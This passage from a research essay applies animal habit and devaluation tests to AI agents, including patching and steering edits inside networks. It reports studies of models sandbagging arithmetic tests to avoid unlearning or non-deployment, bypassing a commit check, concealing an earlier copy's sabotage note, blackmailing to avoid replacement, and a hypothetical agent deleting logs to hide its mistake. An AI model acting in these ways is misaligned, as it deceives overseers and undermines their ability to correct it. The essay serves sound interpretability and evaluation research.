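Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) applied both criteria to the same animals in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*. The 27 mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink, on a schedule that made the drink available at unpredictable times. Some mice had two days on the final version of this schedule and others had seven. For the devaluation test, each mouse drank its fill of one flavour and then had ten minutes with a lever that produced nothing. Mice with two days of training pressed less after filling up on the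 flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other. Mice with seven days pressed about equally in both cases.

In the second test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which restarted the wait. The mice with longer training pressed more and so received fewer drinks. The two criteria agreed here, which is some evidence that they measure related things, but the pigeon example shows that researchers can't assume they will always agree.

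### Three edits to a network

*Impairments in action–outcome learning in schizophrenia* describes a version for people, in which pressing a button made a vending machine drop a snack with probability 0.2. One of the two snacks also dropped with probability 0.2 in each second without a press, so pressing did not change its probability. The other snack never dropped without a press, so pressing raised its probability by 0.2.

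The same subtraction shows what a researcher could change in a network. If the values of outcomes simply add up, the lead of an action over its alternative is

lead = (p₁ − p₀) × v + r.

Here p₁ is the agent's predicted probability of the outcome if it takes the action, p₀ is its predicted probability under the alternative, v is what the outcome is worth to the agent, and r is everything else for or against the action. Suppose the log-file agent wants the record of its mistake gone and values that at 10, while the risk of deleting the log counts for −2. It predicts that the record will certainly be gone if it deletes the log and will certainly remain if it doesn't, so p₁ = 1 and p₀ = 0. The net advantage of deleting the log is then (1 − 0) × 10 − 2 = 8.

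A removal edit sets p₁ to 0, so the agent predicts that the record will survive deletion. A guarantee edit sets p₀ to 1, so the agent predicts that the record will disappear even without deletion. Devaluation leaves both predictions unchanged and sets v to 0, perhaps by moving the activations towards those from runs in which mistakes carry no penalty. Each edit changes the lead from 8 to −2, so the agent should stop deleting the log.

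The edits are still useful together, because other explanations of the deletion predict different patterns:

| Why the agent deletes the log | Removal edit | Guarantee edit | Devaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| To erase the record | Less likely | Less likely | Less likely |
| The pattern for "gone" directly favours the word "delete" | Less likely | Unchanged or more likely | Unchanged |
| Concern about the record draws it to act on the log, whatever the action does | Unchanged | Unchanged | Less likely |
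| To free disk space | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Deleting large files is a routine response to a full disk | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If only the removal edit works, the researcher may have weakened a link between the pattern for "gone" and the word "delete". The guarantee edit checks for this by adding that pattern where the network evaluates the alternative. If the pattern only makes the word "delete" more likely, adding it should not make deletion less likely. If only devaluation works, the agent may resemble the pigeon, in that the record matters to it but its choice doesn't depend on what deletion would do.

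The table assumes that each edit changes only one thing, but each could easily change more. A removal edit might make the network predict that the whole command will fail, so that it no longer predicts the freed disk space either. A guarantee edit might make the network treat the log as already deleted, leaving nothing to delete. A guarantee edit might also directly raise the probability of the alternative, whatever outcome it guarantees. The marmoset experiment suggests controlling for this by guaranteeing a different outcome that the agent values about equally but that deleting the log doesn't produce. Devaluation might make the agent care less about everything. The researcher can check by giving the agent a second action with a different outcome, like the rat's chain and sugar water, and seeing whether the agent still takes that action.

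To separate the last two rows, the researcher has to edit the predicted disk space instead, because a routine should continue after that edit.

The edits also have an advantage over the animal test of contingency. A rat has to learn from experience that pressing no longer makes a difference, so the experimenter can't withhold feedback while it learns. An edit changes the prediction at once, so the network's first choice afterwards can serve as the test.

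### When the action doesn't change

An unchanged action is harder to interpret than a changed one. Heyes and Dickinson warn that it may mean only that the experimenter changed the wrong thing. For example, thirst makes a rat value sugar water more, and work harder for it, only if the rat has previously drunk it while thirsty. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes the same pattern after other changes in motivation. Feeding rats that learned to press while hungry, for instance, changes their pressing only after they have tasted the food while no longer hungry.

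This problem also affects research on human habits. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits in people through long training, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. One group practised twice with each signal and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes from one wrist, told the students, and tested them without delivering any shocks. The students who had trained longer were no more likely to keep pressing for the disconnected wrist. Two of the other four experiments were attempts to repeat the only published success.

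Two groups of researchers later repeated that study, in which people pressed keys for snacks and then ate one of them until they were full. They too found no effect of longer training. But most of their participants kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten, and the researchers concluded that the task created habits in a single day.

In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that these people still wanted the snack, perhaps because they had stopped eating early or planned to take the food home. The researchers replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds, each of which added to the participant's payment. After one or three days of training, participants read a message saying that one of the two would now reduce their payment. The 107 students rated how pleasant they found each picture and then took a test without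 rewards.

This time most students stopped. A statistical method for grouping similar responses put 71 students in a group that adjusted strongly and 36 in a group that adjusted less. Longer training was associated with more adjustment, the opposite of what we would expect if the responses were habits. The students who adjusted less also rated the devalued picture as more pleasant than the others did. Across all the students, the correlation between the strength of the devaluation and the change in pressing was 0.32. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found correlations of 0.20 and 0.28 when they reanalysed the two snack studies using the change in how much people liked each snack.

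These correlations leave most of the differences between people unexplained, and the new experiment changed both the reward and the method of devaluation, with no comparison group that ate snacks. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that every apparent habit in the earlier studies was a failed devaluation. But it does show that continued pressing in those studies was not reliable evidence of a habit, even though the snack had become less pleasant on average.

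The formula shows why a partial devaluation may not change what the agent does. If devaluation lowers the worth of erasing the record from 10 to 4, deletion still leads by 4 − 2 = 2, so the agent still deletes the log, and does so entirely to erase the record.

Before concluding anything from an unchanged action, a researcher should therefore check that the outcome lost its value in each case, since an average can hide failures. The researcher could offer the agent another way to erase the record that has a small drawback. If the agent still accepts, the devaluation has failed. The agent's behaviour before the change also affects what the test can show. Some students in the less responsive group never pressed for the devalued picture during the test, but they had pressed so little beforehand that their scores could hardly fall. Likewise, if an agent deletes the log in only 2% of runs before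 an edit, even a perfect edit can lower that rate by only two percentage points.

### Disrupting outcome prediction in the human brain

A successful devaluation may still leave behaviour unchanged if something prevents the new value from affecting the choice. In *Distinct contributions of anterior and posterior orbitofrontal cortex to outcome-guided behavior*, Liu, Porter and colleagues (2025) produced this failure in people by disturbing brain networks with magnetic pulses. The orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain above the eyes, helps link cues to the outcomes they predict.

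On the first day, 48 participants learned which images came with a sweet or savoury food smell. On the second day, they chose between images paired with the two smells, ate a meal that matched one of the smells, and chose again with no smells delivered. The researchers stimulated a site on the side of the frontal lobe that was strongly connected to either the front or the back part of the orbitofrontal cortex. Each participant also completed a session with only sham stimulation.

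Compared with the sham, stimulation aimed at the back part before the meal made people more likely to choose images for the food they had just eaten (p = 0.00036). Stimulation aimed at the front part had no detectable effect at that stage (p = 0.655), so disturbing a nearby network was not enough. Yet the meal made the matching smell less pleasant whichever treatment people received. Those who received the back-part stimulation therefore liked the food less but failed to apply this when choosing an image. *Prefrontal cortex interactions with the amygdala in primates* describes an earlier stimulation study with the same combination of normal ratings and poorly adjusted choices.

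Stimulating the front part before learning on the first day also made people choose the sated food more often on the second day (p = 0.015). Liu and colleagues conclude that the front part helps people learn what each image predicts and the back part helps them use that knowledge. The evidence for this division is uneven, because the effect of first-day stimulation did not differ significantly between the two stimulation groups (p = 0.37).

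The pleasantness ratings are the most useful part of the design for a test on a network. They ruled out the possibility that people kept making the same choice because the meal hadn't devalued the food, so the researchers could place the failure between the food's value and the choice of image. But the pulses disrupted a process without introducing a particular new prediction. The results show that people normally need that process to adjust their choices, which is less specific than what a successful removal or guarantee edit would show.

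### A devaluation test for machines

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a version of devaluation for AI agents. They want to know whether a machine could help explain compulsive behaviour, in which people repeat an action despite its unwanted consequences. Theories differ on whether the cause is weak goal-directed control or excessively strong habits. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does time pressure reveal habits?* that an ordinary devaluation test can't separate these explanations, because either would make a person keep responding.

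In the proposed experiment, an agent learns through rewards to give particular responses to particular cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer. The researcher then makes one outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless, and tests both copies without feedback. The researcher checks whether each copy knows which response earns which outcome. Finally, the researcher silences the pathway inside the network that links cues directly to responses.

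If strong habits are responsible, only the copy with long training should keep responding for the worthless outcome. It should still predict correctly what each response earns, and silencing the pathway should make it stop responding. If weak goal-directed control is responsible, both copies should keep responding and predict outcomes poorly, and silencing the pathway should not stop them. Manusky and colleagues ran a similar test in mice. When they inhibited the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, mice with long training became sensitive again both to the value of the drink and to whether pressing delayed it.

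Schulz and Scheuber give most weight to the silencing step. A language model is trained on many descriptions of habits and might reproduce the expected behaviour from them. Silencing a pathway leaves the model's input unchanged, so the input can't explain a change in behaviour. Suppose the log-file agent kept deleting logs after both the missing record and the free disk space had been successfully devalued. If silencing the habit pathway then stopped the deletion, that would be good evidence of a routine. But the researcher must be able to tell the habit pathway from the goal-directed one, and Schulz and Scheuber accept that this won't be possible in some agents.

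## Changing the consequence in the prompt or the environment

Before examining a network's internals, a researcher can try the much easier test of changing the consequence in the agent's instructions or surroundings and running the agent again. For the log-file agent, the researcher could add a line about a backup to the server's documentation, then compare how often the agent deletes the file with and without that line.

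### A game and a chatbot

CoinRun is a two-dimensional video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In the standard version the coin is always at the far right of the level, so an agent trained on it may learn to get the coin or may just learn to go right. Earlier researchers had tested this by putting the coin in front of the agent, which ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. Ward and colleagues applied their behavioural definition to this result and concluded that the agent had not intended to get the coin, or at least that the coin alone was not enough reason for it to go to the end. Another agent, trained on levels with the coin in many places, stopped heading for the end when the coin was in front of it, so by the same definition it did intend to get the coin.

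The evidence about the second agent is weaker, because an agent that moved towards anything coin-shaped would have done the same, much as the pigeon pecked at its signal. But a game has an advantage as a test, because moving a coin gives the agent no hint about what anybody wants it to do.

Ward and colleagues also applied their definition to GPT-4 by changing its prompts, in short demonstrations now mainly of historical interest. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 answered that the user should call the emergency number and not attempt self-treatment. When the user added that an ambulance was already coming, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, it had given its original answer partly to get the user to seek help. In another demonstration, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped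 hinting if the user had already said the word, and continued if the user said "apple".

A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added "I already know how to make C-4", it refused. The added sentence guarantees the outcome that the user knows how to make C-4, and it changed GPT-4's behaviour. Read literally, the definition therefore has the strange implication that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives.

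Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text was for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have known already, and the explicit mention of C-4 may have led it to give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. They accept that, under the second explanation, the teaching may have been intentional. This seems too generous to the test, because if the name of the explosive caused the refusal, the experiment is not evidence about whether GPT-4 wanted the user to learn the recipe. A simple control would be to add "I don't know how to make C-4", which names the explosive without guaranteeing the outcome. If GPT-4 refused again, the guarantee could not be the reason.

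The same problem can affect any edit to a prompt, including the mention of a backup. The new words can remind the model of a rule, suggest what the user wants, or make the situation look like a test.

### Model forensics

By 2026, researchers had turned this kind of test into a procedure for investigating worrying behaviour. They call the work model forensics, or model incrimination when investigating whether a model meant harm. *Model Incrimination*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes two steps. The investigator first reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, to collect possible explanations. The investigator then edits the prompt or the environment in ways that should have different effects depending on which explanation is right. Nobody knows the true reason for a model's action, so the paper relies on agreement between independent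 experiments. It tests the procedure in six simulated environments.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* sketches one of these investigations. Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, had to add an automatic check to a software library and then commit a file (save it to the project's official history). The library already contained many errors of the kind the check detects, so the check blocked the commit. Kimi was supposed to fix the errors, but in 13% of runs it bypassed the check instead. Its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would take.

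If Kimi was avoiding effort, it should take the shortcut less often when there are fewer errors to fix, and the rate fell smoothly as the researchers removed errors. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes say, when asked about the situation from the outside, that the errors should be left alone, but it never did. The smooth fall is better evidence than a single edit would be, because a misleading cue would have to weaken in step with the number of errors to produce the same pattern.

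The researchers also tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would object to its shortcuts. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, expecting that if it knew, it would show less of its work more often after taking a shortcut. Kimi didn't do this, but that is only weak evidence that it didn't know. It may have recognised the test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to take shortcuts but not to hide them.

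*Why Did My Model Do That?* (Aditya and Gerson) describes a case where a model may have had several reasons for one action. Kimi K2.5 had to improve an email asking investors for money, and found a legal review showing that the company's main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, it added a warning to the email. When the researchers replaced the review with something mundane, it never did. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, and the rate fell to about 3% only when they removed several possible reasons together. Moving the client from Myanmar to Sweden made little difference by itself but a noticeable difference once other reasons were gone. The charity donor would behave the same way, since she keeps giving until she is certain to get two of her three benefits whether or not she gives.

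Changing the email's recipient also had a large effect. Kimi added the warning in 88% of runs when writing to the company's board, 65% for new investors, 29% for a reporter, 23% for a regulator and 11% for a landlord. A reporter or a regulator could do more about the surveillance than an investor, so Aditya and Gerson conclude that Kimi was partly protecting people who might lose money. That is plausible, but the recipient also changes what an email would normally contain, since few people discuss their clients with their landlord, for example.

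Sometimes the consequence matters less than it seems to. In another of Aditya and Gerson's environments, DeepSeek R1 found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had made a maths test too easy so that nobody could properly assess models for use in autonomous weapons. When asked whether it had seen anything suspicious, R1 concealed the note in 46.9% of runs. It did so in only 7.4% of runs when the note came from a whistleblowing employee, even though the consequence for the weapons was the same. Aditya and Gerson conclude that R1 concealed the note mostly to be consistent with its earlier self.

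### The dispute over o3

The most instructive disagreement concerns o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In the simulation, a model about to take an arithmetic test finds a documentation file. According to the file, the developers won't deploy a model that scores above 50%, and will train it to forget its arithmetic. Some models then give wrong answers on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, apparently to avoid these consequences.

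Aditya and Gerson mainly studied this behaviour in R1, because they could read its full reasoning. R1 could certainly do the sums. When they reversed the rule so that a *low* score triggered the consequences, it scored low in only 5 of 432 runs. But its reasoning often showed confusion about what the user wanted. The prompt opened by saying that the user wanted to see whether the model could be deployed, while the file said that a good score would prevent deployment, and R1 sometimes took this as a hint to do badly. They tried two edits that clarified the user's wishes without telling the model to do its best:

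- They deleted the opening sentence about deployment, padded the file with routine documentation, and marked the section on consequences as being for developers only.
- They moved the rule into a record of past changes to the file. An entry there explained that the developers had removed the rule because models shouldn't see it during testing, but that it still applied.

Sandbagging largely disappeared in both o3 and R1 after either edit. The original write-up concluded that confusion fully explained both models' behaviour.

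A researcher who had worked on *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, an earlier study of o3 in a similar simulation, disagreed. That study had varied the consequence of a high score. o3 sandbagged to avoid losing deployment or its abilities, but not when a high score meant someone would update a spreadsheet, the model would lose points, or the EU would tighten or loosen its regulations. General confusion about the instructions should have affected those versions too.

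The other side replied that the confusion was specific to deployment, because only a consequence about deployment contradicts a prompt that asks whether the model can be deployed. A fair comparison would remove that question from the prompt and then vary the consequence. The critic had data for this comparison, from 200 runs per condition. With a minimal prompt that didn't mention deployment, the original consequences still produced an accuracy gap of 10.6 percentage points. With another such prompt, the threat of unlearning alone produced a gap of 14.4 percentage points, and the threat of not being deployed produced a gap of 5.1. The consequences involving the spreadsheet, the points and the regulations still produced no significant gap. The person who had raised the objection agreed that these results answered it, and had already withdrawn the claim that confusion was a full explanation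 for o3.

They still disagreed about method. The critic argued that some combination of edits will make almost any bad behaviour disappear, so investigators could always call a model confused. The critic added that models also talk themselves into believing that their actions were what the user wanted. The reply was that nobody had searched for edits that worked on o3. The researchers had developed the two edits on R1 to target one specific confusion, then tried them unchanged on o3.

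For o3, the comparison between consequences is the stronger evidence. The two edits that stopped the sandbagging also made the consequences less prominent or suggested that the model should disregard them, so they might also have stopped a model that really wanted to be deployed from sandbagging. Swapping the consequence changes less. It is still an imperfect test, because a threat to erase a model's skills may look like a hint about the desired score in a way that a spreadsheet update doesn't. But it supports the earlier study's modest claim that avoiding the consequences explains *some* of o3's sandbagging. For R1, confusion remains the likelier explanation, although the investigators had not yet tried the same range of consequences on it.

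### Editing the model's written reasons

A chain of thought is also text, so researchers can edit the reasons in it. In one simulation, a model that is about to be replaced discovers an executive's affair and can use it for blackmail. Models that choose blackmail sometimes write that their own survival comes first. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether such sentences affect the decision.

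One study collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models. At every sentence, it had the model rewrite the text from that point on 100 times, then compared what the model did when the sentence's meaning was present and when it was absent. Removing a sentence once is often not enough, because the model may express the same idea a few lines later. The study therefore kept removing the idea until it no longer reappeared, and counted the attempts. Statements about self-preservation took one to four attempts, the fewest of any category.

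Removing these statements made almost no difference to what the models did. Macar and colleagues measured the change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of results have identical proportions. For statements about self-preservation, the divergence was about 0.001 to 0.003. If a model had only two options and chose blackmail half the time, a divergence of 0.003 would mean a shift of about four percentage points. Removing sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect.

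Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements are probably rationalisations, and that the result challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. The second conclusion is less well supported, because the experiment removed a stated reason without changing the consequence. The model could still read in the prompt that it was about to be replaced, and it could use that prediction without writing it down.

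It also showed that the source of an edit matters. When the researchers inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, 24.5% had no visible effect on the text that followed, compared with 11.4% of sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself at that point. A model may ignore or overwrite a sentence that doesn't fit its own reasoning, so a handwritten edit that fails may only show that the sentence was out of place.

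Other parts of the prompt can have much larger effects than the written reasons. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a blackmail experiment in which the prompt told Claude Opus 4.1 to consider what its situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. Removing that instruction cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%, even though the model still faced deletion.

### Raising and lowering the stakes

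If a model weighs consequences, its choices should depend on how much is at stake. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) tested this by pairing each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms. In each of the 252 resulting conflicts, a model could protect its goal only by causing the harm.

They first had the language model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct compare pairs of goals (which would be worse to lose?) and pairs of harms (which is more severe?), and used the answers to give every goal and harm a score. Then they presented the conflicts and measured how strongly the network favoured the harmful answer over refusal. They predicted this lead with a simple sum:

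lead = a + b × (importance of the goal) − c × (severity of the harm),

where a, b and c are constants fitted to some of the conflicts. On conflicts left out of the fitting, the formula explained 55.8% of the variation. Importance alone explained 23.4% and severity alone 30.2%. Letting the effect of a goal depend on which harm it was paired with raised the figure only to 59.2%. So for this model, adding up the values of separate outcomes, as the earlier calculations about Bob and the log file did, is a reasonable approximation.

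But the results also depended heavily on how the researchers presented a conflict. In 94 conflicts written as short scenarios, the model chose the harmful action in 47.8% of responses when it described its next step in a sentence, and in 73.8% when it had to issue a command to a software tool. In a simulated mailbox, the rate was 45.3% when the prompt stated the facts and the harmful option, and 2.8% when the model had to find the facts and work out the option itself. However, 84% of the runs in that last condition ended without the model either causing the harm or refusing to. An edit that makes a consequence harder to discover can therefore make it seem that the model doesn't care about that consequence.

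Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found a case where the stakes made no detectable difference. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries, and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings were consistent, predicting 94.4% of choices the researchers had held back. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. If its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without seeing the prize.

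Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that produced a winner, which is no better than chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. The models could have done better, because telling them how important it was to perform well produced the better entry 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations. Entries written for harmful prizes did worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no specified prize, though the models may have been responding to the harmful wording and not to the prospect of the harm.

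The two studies are compatible. In Jaipersaud and Creager's conflicts, the model's answer decides the outcome, whereas extra effort in the competition only makes winning somewhat more likely. The difference between p₁ and p₀ in the earlier formula is therefore small for the competition, so even a highly valued outcome gives little reason to try harder. Or, as Zhou and Ackerman suggest, the rankings may describe how models answer questions about outcomes and have little to do with what the models act to achieve. Either way, a model's stated preference for an outcome is not good evidence that it will work to bring it about.

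### Asking other models to predict the result

A language model can reproduce behaviour from its training text, so an agent told about a backup might delete fewer logs because that is how stories about hidden mistakes usually continue. Schulz and Scheuber propose a control for this problem, which they call a forecast. It works as follows:

1. Before the experiment, the researcher decides what to measure and how close a prediction must be to count as correct.
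2. At least two models from other developers read the same text as the model under study and predict the result. They make one prediction for a person who has read the text and another for a model that has. The researcher repeats this with several wordings.
3. The researcher asks the forecasting models whether they already know the study, and if possible includes one trained before it appeared.
4. The researcher runs the experiment repeatedly and compares the results with the forecasts.

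The forecasting models must come from other developers because a copy of the model under study would share its peculiarities as well as its knowledge of the literature.

Schulz and Scheuber tried this on a published study in which GPT-4 scored higher on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about traumatic events, then lower after reading a relaxation exercise. Three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of the two changes for a human reader, so the study couldn't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a plausible continuation of the text. When the researchers repeated the experiment on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score consistently fell further after the relaxation texts than any forecast. That result would be worth investigating inside the network, but it isn't evidence of anxiety.

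The control was designed for claims about human psychiatric conditions, and a correct forecast is weaker evidence about intention. An agent that wants to erase a record is also easy to predict, so a correct forecast doesn't rule out that intention. It does show that the experiment can't distinguish such an agent from one that is continuing a familiar story.

Comparing a method with what someone could infer from the text alone is also useful more generally. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator look for explanations of surprising behaviours by testing 5 to 15 prompt edits on each behaviour, with 30 responses per edit. In one case, misleading parameter names in the prompt caused a model to make a coding error. The researchers then asked other AI agents to predict which edits would change the behaviour. Agents that could also use tools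 for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The tools usually described the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed that the first caused the second. Karvonen and colleagues recommend testing causal claims by changing the prompt or the activations, but warn that a clean change is often hard to design.

### What a better prompt leaves open

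Careful wording can solve part of the problem. For the log-file agent, a researcher could compare "the nightly backup includes the logs" with "the nightly backup excludes the logs". Both lines mention backups and logs, so the mention alone can't explain a difference in how often the agent deletes the file. A backup copy should make deletion less likely if the agent wants the record gone, and more likely if it wants disk space but would rather keep the log.

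If the agent deletes the log less often when the backup includes it, it may have predicted that the record would survive. Or it may have predicted that someone could notice the deletion by comparing the server with the backup, in which case it was trying not to get caught deleting the log, whatever its reason for deleting it. If the agent deletes the log equally often in both cases, it may not care about the record, or it may never have connected the backup with deleting the log. The researcher could ask the agent whether the record would survive, but a correct answer would show only that the agent can work this out when asked, not that it did so when it chose to delete the log.

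## Finding and editing a predicted future inside a network

To learn what an agent predicted at the moment it chose, a researcher has to find the prediction in the network's activations and change it there. Chess is a good example because players often choose a move for what it will let them do later. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, without the program's search through possible lines of play. The network alone takes one position as input and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass through 15 layers.

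In one of the paper's puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The paper counts each player's turns separately, so the rook move is the third. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of that third move, and the experiment tests whether the network's choice to give up the knight depends on the rook move.

Leela is easier to edit than a language model because it treats each of the board's 64 squares as a token with its own activations. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it would store information about a future move in the activations for the squares involved.

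### Pairs that differ in the consequence

The researcher first needs pairs of inputs that differ in the consequence and in little else, because a patch can also carry over any other difference. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues generated a few hundred altered positions, each made by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept the changes that cut Leela's probability for the right move to below 10%. They then discarded any change that also made a much smaller chess network clearly less likely to choose the right move. Such changes tend to spoil the move for an obvious reason, such as a new enemy pawn that guards the landing square. Of the remaining changes, they used the one that affected the small network's output least. A network that relies on simple patterns would therefore treat the two positions in a pair much the same, although the winning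 plan works in only one of them.

For the log-file agent, the pair could be the two lines of documentation saying that the nightly backup includes the logs or excludes them. A weak language model could be used in place of the small network. If it can't predict whether the record would survive, but still deletes the log less often when the documentation says the backup includes it, the wording itself is probably affecting its behavior.

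### A probe that can't rely on cues

Next, the researcher trains a probe for the consequence, using runs in which the usual cues don't reliably indicate whether it will occur. *Searching for Goals* shows why this matters. It reports experiments on an agent that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters. Probes trained on the agent's activations predicted its current goal well, but probes trained on the raw game state did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and possessions usually make the next goal obvious. Steering the agent with the directions the probes had learned did not make it pursue other goals.

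The probes can't establish the write-up's conclusion that the agent doesn't explicitly represent these goals. If a probe can already read the goal from the input, a probe on the activations will do no better, whatever else the network has computed. The failed steering is better evidence, but the probes may have learned directions for cues, such as a nearby cow, rather than for goals.

The researchers had more success when they changed the network's weights, the numbers that training sets. They trained a copy of the agent on a new reward, such as one for killing cows, and moved the weights that had changed most into the original. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the copy. Changing the weights produces a different agent, so it can't show why the original acted as it did. In both experiments, the researchers were trying to change what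 the agent pursues, not what it predicts an action will lead to.

A probe should therefore beat both a probe trained on the raw input and one trained on an untrained network. Jenner and colleagues made the second comparison. Their probe identified the landing square of the third move with 92% accuracy, while the same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights. Leela's training had evidently made the third move easy to read, and the probe wasn't computing the move itself.

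### Choosing the place, making the edit and measuring it

Leela has 15 layers, each with 64 squares, giving 960 places to edit. Jenner and colleagues patched each one separately. In the early layers, the largest effect came from the square that differed between the two positions, since nothing else in the input had changed. In the last layers, it came from the landing square of the first move, which the network uses to compute its final scores. An edit to a prediction belongs between these stages, after the network has computed the prediction but before it has chosen a move. A researcher who tries hundreds of places should choose one using half of the runs and measure its effect on the other half, because the largest of 960 effects will be partly due to luck.

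A patch replaces h(recipient) with h(donor), where h stands for the activations at the chosen layer and position. Its effect is the fall in the log-odds of the action:

effect = L(before) − L(after), where L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

and p is the probability of the action. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0. A fall of 1.88 takes it to 13%, and the same fall takes 90% to 58%. Log-odds are more useful here than probabilities because a network that is almost certain can lose a good deal of support for an action while its probability barely moves. If there are only two options, the log-odds equal the difference between the network's final scores for them, which makes them the closest measurable thing to an action's lead over its alternative. For the log-file agent, the researcher would use ln(p(delete) / p(alternative)) and multiply the probabilities of a command's tokens to get the probability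 of the command.

In the same notation, steering is

h(new) = h(old) + α × d,
d = average h when the outcome follows − average h when it does not.

The direction can also come from the weights of a probe, or from calculating which small change in the activations would most alter a chosen quantity. In the second case, the researcher can scale the direction to the typical size of the activations at that layer, so that a strength of 0.5 means an edit half that size.

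Patching needs far less data than steering and inserts activations that the network produced itself, but they carry the peculiarities of one pair of inputs. Steering averages over many inputs, so those peculiarities mostly cancel out, but the researcher has to find a suitable steering strength.

### Inserting a corrupted state or restoring a clean one

Jenner and colleagues call the original position clean and the altered one corrupted. They patched activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. If this makes the right move less likely, the activations that were replaced held information the network needed for its choice. A researcher can also patch clean activations into one place in the corrupted run. If the right move becomes likely again, the information in those activations was enough to restore it.

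Corrupting a prediction and restoring it can give different results. Suppose the network stores two copies of the prediction that the record will be gone, and either copy is enough to make the agent delete the log. Corrupting one copy then changes nothing, but restoring one copy in a run where both are corrupted brings the deletion back. Or suppose the agent deletes the log only if it predicts both that the record will be gone and that nobody will notice. Corrupting either prediction stops the deletion, but if both are corrupted, restoring one is not enough to bring it back. So if an edit fails in one direction, it is worth trying the other.

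A removal edit inserts a corrupted state. To make the opposite edit, the researcher would start with a night when the agent knows there is a backup and leaves the log alone, then insert the prediction that deleting the log will erase the record.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) did something close to both with Qwen-3 language models. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should continue with "an", because the word after that will be "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen split the activations into features and found some that represented the upcoming word. Where a model correctly wrote "an", setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Where it wrongly wrote "a", multiplying them by five made "an" more likely. Neither edit did much in sentences where "a" was correct. "A" is the more common word, so a model can write it without predicting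 the word after it. An agent could likewise take its default action without predicting the consequence.

### What the edit did to Leela's choice

At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average. Jenner and colleagues compared this with patching the most influential of the 61 other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the first move. That lowered the log-odds by 0.55 on average.

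They also found a connection through which the third move could influence the first. An attention head in layer 12 (a component that moves information between tokens) often carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's landing square. The strength of this connection is one of about 1.5 million numbers, and setting it to zero lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

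Other heads connect squares in the pattern of a particular piece's moves. Jenner and colleagues blocked the information that leaves the third move's landing square through the "rook heads", which let the network represent the rook on h4 but hid what a rook there would attack. This kind of edit lowered the log-odds of the right first move by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles with a longer winning line. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

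These results come from positions chosen to make looking ahead necessary. Of 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues used the 22,500 or so that Leela solved and the small network did not. In 83% of those, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects are weaker in the other 17%. The experiment shows only that Leela sometimes looks ahead.

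The patched activations carried information about the network's own later move. The result shows that the first move depends on a planned third move, but not what outcome either move is meant to achieve. A test of whether the network aims at an outcome has to change an outcome it predicts in the world, such as the enemy king being trapped. Blocking the rook heads comes closer, because which squares a rook attacks is a fact about the board. But that edit only hides information and doesn't make the network predict that the king will escape.

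### Further ahead and along rival lines

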